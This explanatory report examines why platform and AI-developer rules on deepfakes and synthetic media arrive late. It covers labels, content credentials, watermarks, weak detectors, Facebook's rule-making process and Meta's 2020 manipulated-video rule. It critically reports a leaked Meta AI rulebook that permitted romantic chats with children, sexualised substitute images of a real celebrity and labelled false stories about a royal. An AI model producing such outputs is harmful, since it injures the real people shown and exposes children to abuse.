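# Why platform rules for synthetic media arrive after the tools that make it

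## What a synthetic-media rule consists of and how its lateness is measured

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that software makes or substantially alters, now mostly with generative AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, trace deepfakes to neural networks of the 2010s, which people soon used for disinformation, scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning nude or sexual images shared or generated without the consent of the person shown. Some US states have had laws against harmful deepfakes since 2019, and the federal Take It Down Act now sets criminal penalties for publishing non-consensual ones. Outside these cases, few laws covered the spread of AI-made content until recently, and the companies involved mostly set the rules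 themselves. Their rules tend to take effect after the public already has the tools. Measuring how late a rule was requires knowing who wrote it, what it consists of and which dates to compare.

### Two kinds of rule-maker

An AI developer's rules govern what people may generate with the model or tool it releases. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) encountered such rules in *DF26* while making fake videos to test detection software. They left fake official statements out of the clips they ordered from commercial generators because the terms of service prohibited them, and the generators refused six other requests. Platforms never had to deal with the clips that these rules blocked.

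Platforms such as Facebook, X and YouTube host and distribute what users post, and their rules govern what may appear there, whichever tool made it. Tool developers set separate rules, which may not cover everything posted to a platform. For example, someone can run an open-source model on a private computer and post the output without it passing through a developer's filter.

Many companies both make synthetic-media tools and run the platforms where people post the results. Gao and colleagues examined 40 popular social media platforms and found that 17 offered their own AI tools. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram and also makes the Meta AI generator, and X has Grok. OpenAI released Sora, which AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes as a social media app for sharing short AI-made videos. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown* gives the app's closing date as 26 April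 2026. A company that does both chooses the tool's release date and writes the posting rule, so it can't attribute a late rule to another company's timetable.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) explains that European law divides the duties along the same line. Under the AI Act, developers have had to put machine-readable marks in their tools' output since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks". That Act lists prominent labels on realistic fakes as a possible measure but doesn't require them. The AI Act's duty to disclose a deepfake doesn't cover people who post in a purely personal capacity, which leaves much of the disclosure to the platforms.

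### The layers of a rule

A company's trust-and-safety team writes the rules on harmful use and makes sure they are applied. Outsiders see only the public rules, such as Meta's Community Standards or a developer's usage policy. According to Meta's *Policies* page, each section of the Community Standards opens with a rationale, then lists what the company forbids and what it can judge only with more context.

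A platform supplements its public rule with longer, unpublished internal guidelines, which include examples for the people who review posts or train the company's models. Automated detection software scans uploads for likely violations, and human reviewers judge what the software or other users flag. Reviewers can escalate a hard post to a small specialist team, which may apply rules that ordinary reviewers cannot. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company's expert teams set policies, train models and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Penalties range from a label or reduced distribution to removal of the post and closure of the account. Finally, users can appeal the outcome.

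A developer's rule has similar layers, but at different points. The company trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters check prompts and outputs, and staff can act against accounts that repeatedly make such requests.

A company can publish a rule with little in place to enforce it. Meta already prohibited impersonating a famous person to defraud people when a fake of that sort came before the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its decisions on individual posts and recommend changes to its rules. The published rule was adequate, but reviewers lacked the means to act on it. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up and told the company to enforce the ban at scale by giving reviewers indicators to look for, such as a mismatch between video and sound.

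Provisions for appeal are often limited too. Thirteen of the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied in mid-2025 described labelling AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way for creators to get a wrong label removed from a genuine photograph or drawing.

### Labels, credentials, watermarks and classifiers

An AI label is a notice on a post that AI made or altered the content. Meta has a standard "AI Info" label and a stronger "High Risk AI" one. Labels work only if people see them, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of the AI labels in their Instagram sample appeared only in the post's description, a click or two away. Goodman, Williams and Hendrix (2025), in *Synthetic Media Policy*, report from a meeting of experts that labelling may lead readers to assume unlabelled posts are accurate, the "implied truth effect". They add that labels do nothing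 for the victims of sexual deepfakes. The makers often announce that these are fake, since their aim is to abuse the person shown.

Platforms get the information for a label in several ways. The cheapest is self-disclosure, which requires the person posting to declare the use of AI. Someone who sets out to deceive will not do so. Even honest creators have a reason to hesitate, because some studies find that audiences engage less with labelled posts. The requirement also varies by platform. In August 2026, Instagram required disclosure for photorealistic video and realistic audio but not for still images, and X required none. The Oversight Board called Meta's dependence on self-disclosure and escalation for labelling video "neither robust nor comprehensive enough".

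Content credentials remove the need to trust the poster. They are signed metadata under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The tool that makes an image writes a short record of what it did, such as "created" or "edited", and ties the record to the file with a cryptographic fingerprint. It then signs the record with a digital certificate, much as a secure website does. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches and checking software reports the tampering. A valid credential establishes who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but C2PA (2025) stresses that it is not a judgement on whether the record's contents are true.

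C2PA acknowledges that the design offers no protection when someone removes the record entirely, and a screenshot is enough to do that. Platforms also remove it routinely. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 files with ten AI tools, posted them on four platforms and downloaded what they could, and found that most of the metadata was gone. A platform may also fail to check for metadata. According to IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images from a tag in the file that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not pick up.

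An invisible watermark sits in the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which one neural network adds a faint pattern to the finished image and a second network later looks for that pattern. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by October 2025. A pattern that survives compression and cropping, or that carries more information, is harder to keep invisible, so the designers have to balance all three. The watermark outlasts much of what destroys metadata, and in the download test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read mostly survived, unlike the others.

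Watermarks fail when an attacker removes or forges them, and Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible. Some developers also do not add watermarks to what their tools produce. A missing signal therefore proves nothing, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's public checking tool draws no definite conclusion when it finds neither credential nor watermark. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that attacks can also make a genuine recording look synthetic, and recommends linking the watermark to the credential so that checking software can recover the credential if it has been stripped.

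A detection classifier needs no cooperation from the developer. Its makers train it on examples of real and fake media, and it then estimates from the content alone how likely a new item is to be fake. It can do badly on media from generators that were not among the examples. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on a 2019 face-manipulation dataset. They measured AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, but only between 44.0% and 69.7% on 2,420 clips from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Human viewers, who watched without sound, recognised 52.6% of the fakes from those seven generators, so manual review is unlikely to do well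 either.

Fakes are harder to detect after they have been shared. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated the effects of circulation on social media. Multimodal models that their makers had tuned to detect fakes caught 46.0% of them before the simulated sharing and 1.4% after it. A platform that relies on classifiers can thus lose the ability to enforce an unchanged rule when a competitor releases a better generator.

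### Four dates and four ways of being late

Each case has four dates: the public release of a capability, the first documented misuse, the adoption of a rule that covers that misuse, and the start of working enforcement. The lag is the time between these dates.

Suppose a company releases a tool that turns one photograph into a talking video, and call that day 0. On day 10 a newspaper reports that users have made a fake video of a mayor confessing to theft. On day 50 the company bans realistic videos of real people without their consent. Outside testers send the tool 20 forbidden requests on day 60, and it refuses 5. They try again on day 110, and it refuses 18. The misuse took 10 days to surface, the rule came 40 days later, and working enforcement took another 60. The lag from the first documented misuse to working enforcement is 100 days.

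That figure leaves open what went wrong. The same mayor's video on day 10 could belong to any of these histories:

| What "late" means | The company's position on day 0 | What happens next | Days from first misuse to working enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing covers such videos | The company writes a ban on day 50; filters work by day 110 | 100 |
| A rule worded for an older technique | A ban on "swapping a face into existing footage" | Reviewers leave the video up, since there was no footage to swap into; new wording on day 50, filters by day 110 | 100 |
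| A rule not enforced | A fitting ban, already a year old | No filter works until day 110 | 100 |
| A rule knowingly loosened | A fitting ban and a working filter | On day 5 managers switch the filter off for public figures, to cut complaints about refusals; they restore it on day 45 | 35 |

Three of the histories have the same measured lag but call for different remedies. The company with no rule needed foresight, or at least a general ban on fraud or harassment broad enough to cover the fake. The company with outdated wording needs to revise it, and the company with an unenforced ban needs staff and software. The shortest lag occurred at the company whose managers removed a protection they already had, so the length of a lag is a poor guide to blame.

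The four dates are not equally reliable. Companies announce releases and usually publish new rules, so those two dates are reliable. The date of the first documented misuse depends on when a journalist, researcher or victim came forward. Misuse may have begun earlier, so any lag counted from that date is a minimum. The date when enforcement began to work is the least certain, because effectiveness is a matter of degree. In March 2026 the publication Indicator posted 105 AI-made images on Instagram, which labelled 15. In September Rijsbosch and colleagues found Instagram labels on 14 of 17 files. The two tests used different tools and the second was very small, so the apparent improvement does not show when labelling began to work. In most cases the date of working enforcement is better given as a range.

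### Whether lateness is a fault

Calling a rule "late" assumes that an earlier rule was possible and would have been better, and there is a good case for that assumption. The developer picks the release date, so any gap before the rule is partly its choice. People also suffer harm during the gap, and a later rule does not undo it. For example, removing a sexual deepfake on day 110 does little about who saw it on day 12.

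The contrary view is that companies need some time to learn what people use a tool for. Staff who write a rule before release have to guess, and if they guess too broadly, the rule covers harmless work. Goodman and colleagues note that strict compliance with Meta's duty to disclose realistic altered media would put labels on a great deal that deceives nobody. They also describe how a US federal court struck down a Californian law on synthetic media, partly out of concern that labels burdened and stigmatised parody. The meaning of "altered" is also shifting, now that phone cameras have AI editing built in. On this view, a company that waits to see how people use a tool and then writes a narrow rule may do better than one that publishes a vague ban on the first day.

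The two positions disagree more about what a company could have known than about delay in general. A company learns something by waiting when people use a tool in ways nobody had described, but very little when the first misuse repeats what people had already done with an older tool. The relevant evidence is therefore what the company had on the day of release: earlier incidents, outside warnings, and its own system card, the report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards that some developers publish at launch. If the system card describes the misuse that follows, the company can hardly claim that it was still learning. The learning argument also has to account for the fact that the company gains the knowledge while someone like the mayor is harmed.

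## How trust-and-safety teams write and revise rules

A company that learns how people are misusing a tool must then write a rule that reviewers and software can apply, and much of the lag can occur at this stage. The best-known process is that of Facebook, whose parent company became Meta in 2021. Facebook described its procedure in 2018, and that June it let reporters from Motherboard, Vice's technology site, sit in on a rule-making meeting. Vice's *The Impossible Job* describes one change to the hate-speech rules in enough detail to follow it from complaint to enforcement. The change had nothing to do with AI, but Facebook's rules on synthetic media go through the same meetings and reach the same reviewers.

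### One rule, from complaint to enforcement

In 2017 Facebook's reviewers removed attacks on women but left up attacks on "women drivers". The rules protected groups defined by characteristics such as sex or race, but adding an unprotected category such as "drivers" removed that protection. That June, ProPublica reported from leaked documents that the rules protected "white men" but not "black children" because age was not a protected characteristic. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, pressed the company the same year to widen its hate-speech rules, though it is unclear whether the leak influenced her. Working groups met over six to eight months, and by August 2018 Facebook was also removing attacks on women drivers.

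Many other changes start with a single post that is difficult to judge. Reviewers at Facebook escalated posts they could not settle through a chain that ended with a team called Risk and Response, which also handled posts about breaking news and posts that a journalist, government or politician had asked about. When no rule fitted, Risk and Response decided in the spirit of the existing rules, and the policy team then tried to write wording that would settle similar posts the same way. During the MeToo movement, for example, women's accounts of abuse broke Facebook's rules, and staff had to work out how to leave them up without abandoning the ban on bullying. YouTube had a similar arrangement much earlier. Type Investigations (2016) describes how Julie Mora-Blanco, a content policy strategist there after Google bought the site in 2006, handled every escalation from the front-line moderators.

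Facebook's policy team took proposed changes to a meeting held every two weeks. According to Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018), attendees included product managers, lawyers, communications and diversity staff, specialists in safety, cybersecurity and counterterrorism, and employees of Community Operations, the department that oversees reviewing. A team first gave a "heads up", a short presentation of a problem it planned to work on. It then collected opinions and data, prepared options and returned with a recommendation for the group to discuss.

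Meta consults outside experts between the two presentations. Whenever it revises a Community Standard, it commits to planning outreach to the people the change affects most and to those with relevant expertise, and to posting a summary beside the new wording. The conversations are private, and Meta (2024) says it typically withholds the names of those it consulted, so outsiders can't easily check whose advice the company took. The experts don't draft the rules. Peter Stern, who managed these relationships at Facebook, told Motherboard that he could think of no case in which an outside group had been involved in writing a policy.

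Facebook's employees write the text of the rules, with examples, and the forum settles most changes. In 2018 the hardest questions went to a weekly meeting that Sandberg had set up. Its members also chose what to raise with the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

An approved rule then has to work in more than a hundred languages. Facebook wanted one global set of rules, so it hired reviewers who spoke the local language and sometimes gave them extra slides on how a violation might look in their country. But Facebook launched in Myanmar in 2011 and had few moderators who spoke Burmese until shortly before Motherboard's report. Its hate-speech software could not yet handle the language, partly because many people there typed in a font that did not follow the international standard for encoding text.

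The next step is to train reviewers. Facebook had about 7,500 reviewers in 2018. By 2020 Facebook and Instagram had 15,000, according to NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, and outside vendors employed the overwhelming majority of them. Most of the people who apply a new rule therefore work for a different company from the people who wrote it. Some changes are small enough to need no retraining, but for others, reviewers have to go back through presentations that can run to hundreds of slides. They may also be applying several rulebooks at once. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* and concluded that they make decisions under multiple policies and pressure to be efficient.

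Automatic enforcement usually comes last, because a classifier needs labelled examples and a new rule has few. *Hard Questions* (Silver, 2018) describes a product team, separate from the policy staff, that builds the detection tools using data from reviewers' decisions. Reviewers choose a reason from a list for each post they remove, but Facebook only began recording those reasons in 2017. In 2018 software found 96% of the nudity that Facebook removed before any user reported it, but only 38% of the hate speech, and the company had too little hate-speech data for the software to do well outside English and Portuguese.

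Teams keep revising rules after launch. Motherboard obtained a hate-speech training presentation that Facebook had changed more than twenty times in five months, sometimes several times within a few days. The company carried over only some of the changes to its public rules.

### Which steps take longest

The fortnightly meeting is a small part of the delay, because a proposal that misses one meeting can go to the next. Working groups and consultation take weeks or months, and for the hate-speech rules they took most of a year. Some questions take longer. In autumn 2018, Simon van Zuylen-Wood, reporting for *Vanity Fair*, watched Facebook staff debate what to do about the phrase "men are scum", a year after the trouble over it had started.

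In urgent cases, Facebook has moved faster through "lockdowns", in which staff cancelled their other meetings, sometimes for weeks, to work on one problem. Facebook Live, a tool for broadcasting video as it happens, opened to all users around April 2016. That October, a 22-year-old man in Turkey used it to broadcast his suicide. A wave of similar videos led to a lockdown from April to June 2017, when engineers gave reviewers access to viewers' comments, faster playback, replay, text transcripts and a timestamp marking the reported moment. Even so, working tools came about eight months after the death in Turkey and fourteen months after Facebook Live's release.

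Justin Osofsky, then Facebook's head of global operations, defended the sequence by telling Motherboard that "until you release live video, you don't fully understand the complexity". This is the argument from learning again, and it has some force, because nobody could have known the volume in advance. But Facebook already had a relevant policy, since a manual that leaked in 2012 told reviewers to escalate self-harm. The reviewers lacked a way to find the reported moment in a long video, and Facebook could have discovered that by giving a few of them some test broadcasts before release. In terms of the four dates, the rule came before the capability and enforcement came long after it.

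After painful mistakes, Osofsky's team held "incident reviews" in which it asked whether the policy was wrong, reviewers had misapplied it, or the tools had failed to bring the post to anyone's attention.

### Why consistency narrows the wording

Kate Klonick, a law professor who interviewed many of the people who built Facebook's and YouTube's moderation systems, describes how both companies moved from standards to rules. In legal theory, "don't drive too fast" is a standard and a speed limit of sixty-five miles an hour is a rule. A standard adapts to circumstances but leaves a lot to the judgment of the person applying it. A rule is easy to apply and check, but it will sometimes catch harmless conduct or miss harmful conduct.

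Facebook's early reviewers had a one-page list of things to delete. Charlotte Willner recalled that before 2008 their guiding principle was, in effect, to take down whatever made them feel bad. YouTube's team of ten also had a one-page list in mid-2006. In 2009 Dave Willner, who became Facebook's first head of content policy, drafted about 15,000 words of internal rules. He and Jud Hoffman, a lawyer, then developed them into a document that had passed eighty pages by the time Klonick wrote. Klonick attributes the change to more users and posts, a more international public, and reviewers from increasingly varied backgrounds.

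The need for reviewers to reach the same decisions did most to shape the wording. Willner told Motherboard that when his team had two moderators judge the same posts independently, they often disagreed. A company whose reviewers disagree in this way "functionally has no policy", he said. Hoffman told Klonick that the first reviewers in Hyderabad had a list of visible features that made a picture impermissibly sexual, and an instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two they were taking down photographs of open-mouthed kissing.

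Willner came to regard the work as technical writing. Reviewers can consistently delete photographs of orange hats but not photographs of ugly clothes. When Facebook's team assessed threats, it asked not whether a threat was believable but whether it specified at least three of four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. The leaked manual gave the example of a threat to stab a named woman at a fraternity party, which has a method, a target and a place. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve did not count as credible.

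Scoring also pushes individual reviewers toward clear-cut rules. Auditors check a sample of their decisions, and one moderator told Motherboard that anyone who fell below 98% accuracy faced consequences. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure gives the target for Facebook's contractors as 95%. Under either target, a reviewer who considers a post as a whole and reaches a sensible but unusual conclusion risks a lower score, so it is safer to stick to what the same moderator called "the most clearly defined lines".

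Simple rules can miss violations that any reader would recognise. In one training slide, Facebook told reviewers to leave up a picture that listed transgender and other identities as mental disorders, because the picture did not depict a person. The company later reversed the instruction. Guy Rosen, then a vice-president of product management, said the choice was either to add an exception and accept more errors, or to keep the rule simple and get unusual cases wrong.

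Synthetic media make this trade harder because the wording that gets the same answer from thousands of reviewers is also the most likely to go out of date. A checkable rule names something a reviewer can see, and often the technique that usually produces it. The 2012 manual told reviewers to remove gory images even if they were fake or digital, but to leave hand-drawn ones and cartoons. This works as long as a reviewer can tell a drawing from a photograph. A rule that depends on how someone made a video, as Meta's 2020 rule on manipulated video did, stops matching the harm as soon as people can make similar videos another way.

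### Why smaller companies can write differently

Most of this evidence comes from Facebook, which is an unusual organisation. Caplan's *Content or Context Moderation?* distinguishes industrial moderation, of which Facebook is the best-known example, from artisanal and community-reliant kinds, and ties the choice between them to a company's mission, business model and team size. Industrial platforms have hundreds of people writing rules and thousands of contractors applying them. Artisanal platforms have a small staff who can discuss a hard post together, so they can use looser wording. Community-reliant platforms, such as Reddit, leave much of the judgement to volunteers. Fairly big companies could also choose discretion, as MySpace did in 2009 when it banned Holocaust denial and gave its moderators wide latitude to delete it.

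AI developers fit none of the three very well. A developer may have a policy team small enough to debate individual cases, but the model has to answer millions of requests without a person deciding each one. The team can write a loose standard and train the model to follow it, or write a list of forbidden outputs and filter for them. With a loose standard, the developer depends on the model's judgement, as Facebook depended on its reviewers', and has the same problem of making that judgement consistent.

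The legal scholar evelyn douek argues that companies make the important moderation choices when they design the system, before anyone judges a single post. They decide which posts reach a person, how fast, and which kind of mistake to risk. These choices matter because even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. In 2018, Facebook asked its reviewers to check more than ten million posts a week and aimed for an error rate below 1%, which would still permit almost 100,000 wrong decisions a week. Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar, argues that moderation is central to the product because selecting what people see is much of what a platform offers its users. On both views, a company that releases a tool before it has built a way to review content has released an unfinished product, however good its written rule.

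### Whether rules follow scandal

Klonick told Motherboard that many of Facebook's rules came from "putting out fires". In *Public Platforms* (2016), Mike Ananny and Gillespie theorize that this happens in a cycle. It starts with a public shock, an incident that makes people notice how a platform works and object to it. Outcry follows in the press or from the people affected, and if it is strong enough, the company makes an exception to its usual practice.

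The main example is Uber. When Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in late October 2012, Uber's software raised fares in response to demand, reportedly to more than double in many cases. After complaints, the company stopped the increases on 1 November and promised to pay drivers twice their normal fee. In July 2014, an investigation by the state's attorney general led to a cap on emergency fares, which Uber extended across the United States but not abroad. That December, a gunman took hostages in Sydney, and people leaving the area faced fares up to four times the normal level. Uber apologised and offered refunds.

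The Sydney episode illustrates why Ananny and Gillespie think governance by shock is inadequate. An outcry concerns one company and one incident, and it fades once the company has responded. They suspect it may even release frustration that could have built support for something more lasting. *Reddit and the Fourth Estate* (2021) adds that a platform that waits for the press will always act late, because journalists cover a violation only once it is bad enough to be news, and the lesser misconduct that led up to it comes to seem normal.

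Press attention also favours some victims over others. In September 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam from the Norwegian author Tom Egeland's account, then suspended him. It also removed the photograph when the editor of the newspaper *Aftenposten* and Norway's prime minister posted it. The editor put an open letter to Zuckerberg on the front page, and within hours Sandberg admitted a mistake and promised to rewrite the rules. Klonick, drawing on a conversation with Willner, thinks Facebook had probably removed the same photograph thousands of times before, when people without press attention posted it.

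These examples are anecdotes, and a company's response to a scandal makes a better story than its inaction. Nahema Marchal and colleagues tested the pattern by comparing news coverage with policy changes. They collected articles published by 26 American and British news outlets between 2005 and the start of 2021, and kept the 19,560 that named Facebook, Twitter or YouTube in the headline and were about the companies themselves. Using a language model, they classified about a third of these as critical of the companies. They also counted 252 substantial changes to the platforms' public policies between 2007 and 2021: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube.

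Their method comes from epidemiology, where researchers might add up a worker's exposure to a chemical. The team added up the negative coverage a platform had received since its last policy change. They then used a survival model, which estimates how the chance of an event varies with time and circumstances, to test whether more negative coverage made the next change more likely. The model allowed a week for the company to react, and controlled for the total amount of coverage, coverage of regulatory action and recent changes by competitors.

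Each additional unit of negative coverage went with a 6% higher likelihood of a policy change. The effect multiplies, so ten additional units would go with an increase of about 79% if it held steady, but it was strongest in the first three months after the previous change and lasted until about the thirty-second week. Coverage that criticised the platform's policies in particular had no stronger effect (5%) than negative coverage in general, and the company's profits made no significant difference. Unexpectedly, a platform was about a third less likely to change its rules when a competitor had recently changed its own, and each unit of coverage of regulatory action lowered the likelihood by 13%. Policy changes had no significant effect on later bad press, so reverse causation is unlikely to explain the link between negative coverage and policy changes.

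This is good evidence that the timing of public rule changes follows bad press, but it doesn't show that scandals produce the rules people demand. Marchal and colleagues did not examine the content of the changes, so a new privacy policy after a row over hate speech counts as a response. They also left out YouTube's community guidelines, and their study is observational, as they acknowledge. More importantly, they counted only changes to public documents. Facebook made 126 such changes over fourteen years, or about nine a year, while the single training presentation that Motherboard obtained changed more than twenty times in five months. Many of those internal changes were probably small clarifications, but most revision still seems to happen out of the press's view and outside Marchal's archive.

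The rival explanation is that platforms adopt the rules they can enforce, and scandal only prompts them to act. The best evidence for it is the internal work: the orange hats, the four-part test for threats, and the many small revisions that did not follow news coverage. Facebook Live also fits. The deaths brought terrible publicity, but the response had to wait until engineers built tools that let reviewers find the relevant moment.

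Better detection doesn't explain why Facebook changed its treatment of the napalm photograph in September 2016. It could already recognise the picture and had been removing copies for years. The only change was who was complaining. A company can also answer a scandal with a rule that its ordinary reviewers could never apply, if it gives the rule to specialists. In October 2016, Facebook's senior policy staff announced that they would allow more posts that were "newsworthy, significant, or important to the public interest", even if they broke the rules. Reviewers can't use a flow chart to decide what is newsworthy, but a small team that sees only escalated posts can try to judge it.

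Bad press has a lot to do with when a platform changes a public rule, while what reviewers can check determines the rule's wording and how widely it applies. Together they can produce a rule that is published soon after a scandal but protects only people whose posts reach the specialists. Meta's reliance on escalation for labelling AI video, which the Oversight Board criticised, seems to be an example. A private person whose face appears in a fake has neither press attention nor an easy way to reach the escalation team.

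### What leaked rulebooks add

Outsiders have learned most of what they know about internal guidelines from reviewers and journalists rather than companies. In 2012, a moderator for the outsourcing firm oDesk leaked its version of Facebook's manual, which included distinctions that the public rules didn't mention. For example, moderators could leave up an empty threat against Paul McCartney but had to remove one against a head of state. In May 2017 the *Guardian* published newer Facebook training documents on sex, terrorism and violence, which Klonick found very similar to the earlier manual. Facebook made its detailed Community Standards public in April 2018. Diggit Magazine's *Why Facebook?* places the decision after the 2017 leak but doesn't show that the leak caused it. Even the longer public text left out thresholds that Motherboard found in leaked slides that year, such as how many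 violations would lead Facebook to remove a page or profile.

Meta kept the equivalent rulebook for its generative AI private, although it asked the public about principles. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes a consultation of more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how chatbots should behave. Participants were open to the technology as long as developers built in transparency and user control. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on the rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta's staff and contractors were using to build and train the products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages.

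The document set out what outputs would be acceptable, with a warning that these were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". For images, it paired requests with examples of what Meta AI could and could not produce:

| Request | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| "Taylor Swift completely naked" | Refusal | Any such image |
| "Taylor Swift with enormous breasts" | Refusal | Any such image |
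| "Taylor Swift topless, covering her breasts with her hands" | Swift clutching an enormous fish to her chest | Swift topless |
| "Kids fighting" | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |
| "Man disemboweling a woman" | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The man attacking her with it |
| "Hurting an old man" | Someone punching or kicking him | Death or gore |

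These rules clearly resemble Willner's method. Nearly all of them draw the line at something visible, such as bare skin, a wound or the point where a weapon touches a body, so two contractors who look at the same picture should agree. The outcome in these entries never depends on whether the person shown agreed to it. When a user asks for a sexual picture of Swift, the fish counts as an acceptable way to refuse, but the user still receives a synthetic image of a real woman made in answer to a sexual request. A disclaimer was not enough to allow the sexual images of Swift, but it was enough for false statements in text, so Meta AI could write an invented story about a living British royal's sexual health if it labelled the story untrue.

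In response to Horwitz's questions, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed passages that had allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the examples in question "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to provide the updated version. It did not comment to Reuters on the Swift entries or the violent ones. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* reports that Stone, responding to TechCrunch about Swift, said the guidelines did not permit nude images.

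The people who train a model learn what a policy means in practice from its examples, so if an example contradicts the policy, they have good reason to follow the example. Stone's defence doesn't account for this, because it treats the general policy as the real rule and a bad example as a mistake in illustrating it. The removal after press questions fits what Marchal and colleagues found about timing, but it took place in a document their method could not have counted, and the public would not have seen the change without the leak.

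A leaked rulebook records only instructions, and Meta AI may have done better or worse in practice. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, still considers such documents among the best available evidence of how these systems are likely to behave. Like a system card, a rulebook also shows what a company had foreseen. By August 2025, Meta's staff had written down three variants of a sexual request about a named celebrity and decided how to answer each.

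douek told Reuters that a platform which allows a user to post troubling content is in a different position from a company that produces the content itself. The law had not settled the matter, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question." Facebook justified leaving up offensive posts partly as respect for its users' speech. The justification weakens when Meta's own model draws the picture. One could reply that the user still chooses the subject, much as someone does with photo-editing software, and that every refusal limits what people can express. But editing software leaves the user to do the work, whereas Meta AI supplies the whole image, and Meta has already chosen which images it will supply.

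The distinction also affects how credibly a company can say it needed time to learn. A platform usually finds out about a new kind of fake after someone has posted it. The maker of a generator receives the request before the image exists, and before release it can test the generator on every request in its own rulebook.

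## Meta's 2020 rule on manipulated video and its rewriting in 2024

Facebook's first rule on deepfakes, adopted in January 2020, targeted a specific technique. It banned videos that AI had altered to make a person seem to say words they never said. The rule did not cover two well-known kinds of misleading video that the public had already seen.

### The videos that came before the rule

Late in 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos that used software to put celebrities' faces on performers' bodies. On 11 December, Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*, described one that used the face of the actor Gal Gadot. According to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*, by mid-January 2018 other Reddit users had built FakeApp, a program that let people without technical skill run the algorithm.

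A video of the other kind, made without AI, spread on Facebook in May 2019. It was real footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Newcomb (2020) recounts in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off ‘Cat and Mouse’ Game* that Facebook declined to remove it. That June, artists tested the company's policy with a deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg, and Facebook left that up too. The company later said that it had moved too slowly to limit the spread of the Pelosi video (BNN Bloomberg, 2020).

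### What Facebook banned in January 2020

Monika Bickert, the company's head of policy, announced the rule on 6 January 2020, two days before she was due to testify to a House subcommittee about online deception. Facebook's *Enforcing Against Manipulated Media* (2020) set two conditions, and a video had to meet both before the company would remove it:

- Someone had edited or synthesised the video in ways an average person would not notice, and it would probably mislead a viewer into thinking that its subject had said words they did not say.
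- The video was the product of AI or machine learning that merged, replaced or superimposed content so that the result looked authentic.

The rule exempted parody and satire. It also exempted videos edited to leave out words or change their order, so an editor could cut the "not" from a politician's sentence without breaking the rule. The rule dates from 7 January 2020, according to its change log (Meta, 2020).

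Meta's 2020 rule did not cover audio without video, such as a fake recording of a telephone call, or still images, however realistic. It also did not cover ordinary editing, so the Pelosi video was still allowed. Invented actions were exempt too, including a silent AI video of a mayor pocketing a bribe. The face-swapped pornography of 2017 also showed invented actions, but Facebook could remove it under its separate ban on nudity.

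In *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020), Bickert told the subcommittee that the company's other policies and its outside fact-checkers would deal with what the ban left out. Critics objected that people made most of the manipulated media on the platform with simple tools and that fact-checking was too slow to stop it spreading, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces new policy on deepfakes & other manipulated media* (2020).

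Meta later told the Oversight Board that it had limited the rule to speech because in 2020 it thought videos of people talking were the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. But reviewers can't see whether a machine-learning program made a video, so the usual argument for wording they can check doesn't fit this rule. Meta also listed the rule among those that need "additional information and/or context to enforce", and the Board had learned from other cases that only specialist teams apply such rules. If the note was accurate, Facebook accepted the gaps left by narrow wording without becoming able to enforce the rule at scale.

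### Twitter's rule and what became of it on X

Twitter announced its own rule on 4 February 2020, four weeks after Facebook. Roth and Achuthan, who worked on site integrity and products there, set out three questions for staff: whether someone had significantly altered or fabricated the media, whether the person posting it had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to threaten public safety or cause serious harm. Twitter could label media that someone had deceptively altered, and a post that was also likely to cause harm was subject to removal.

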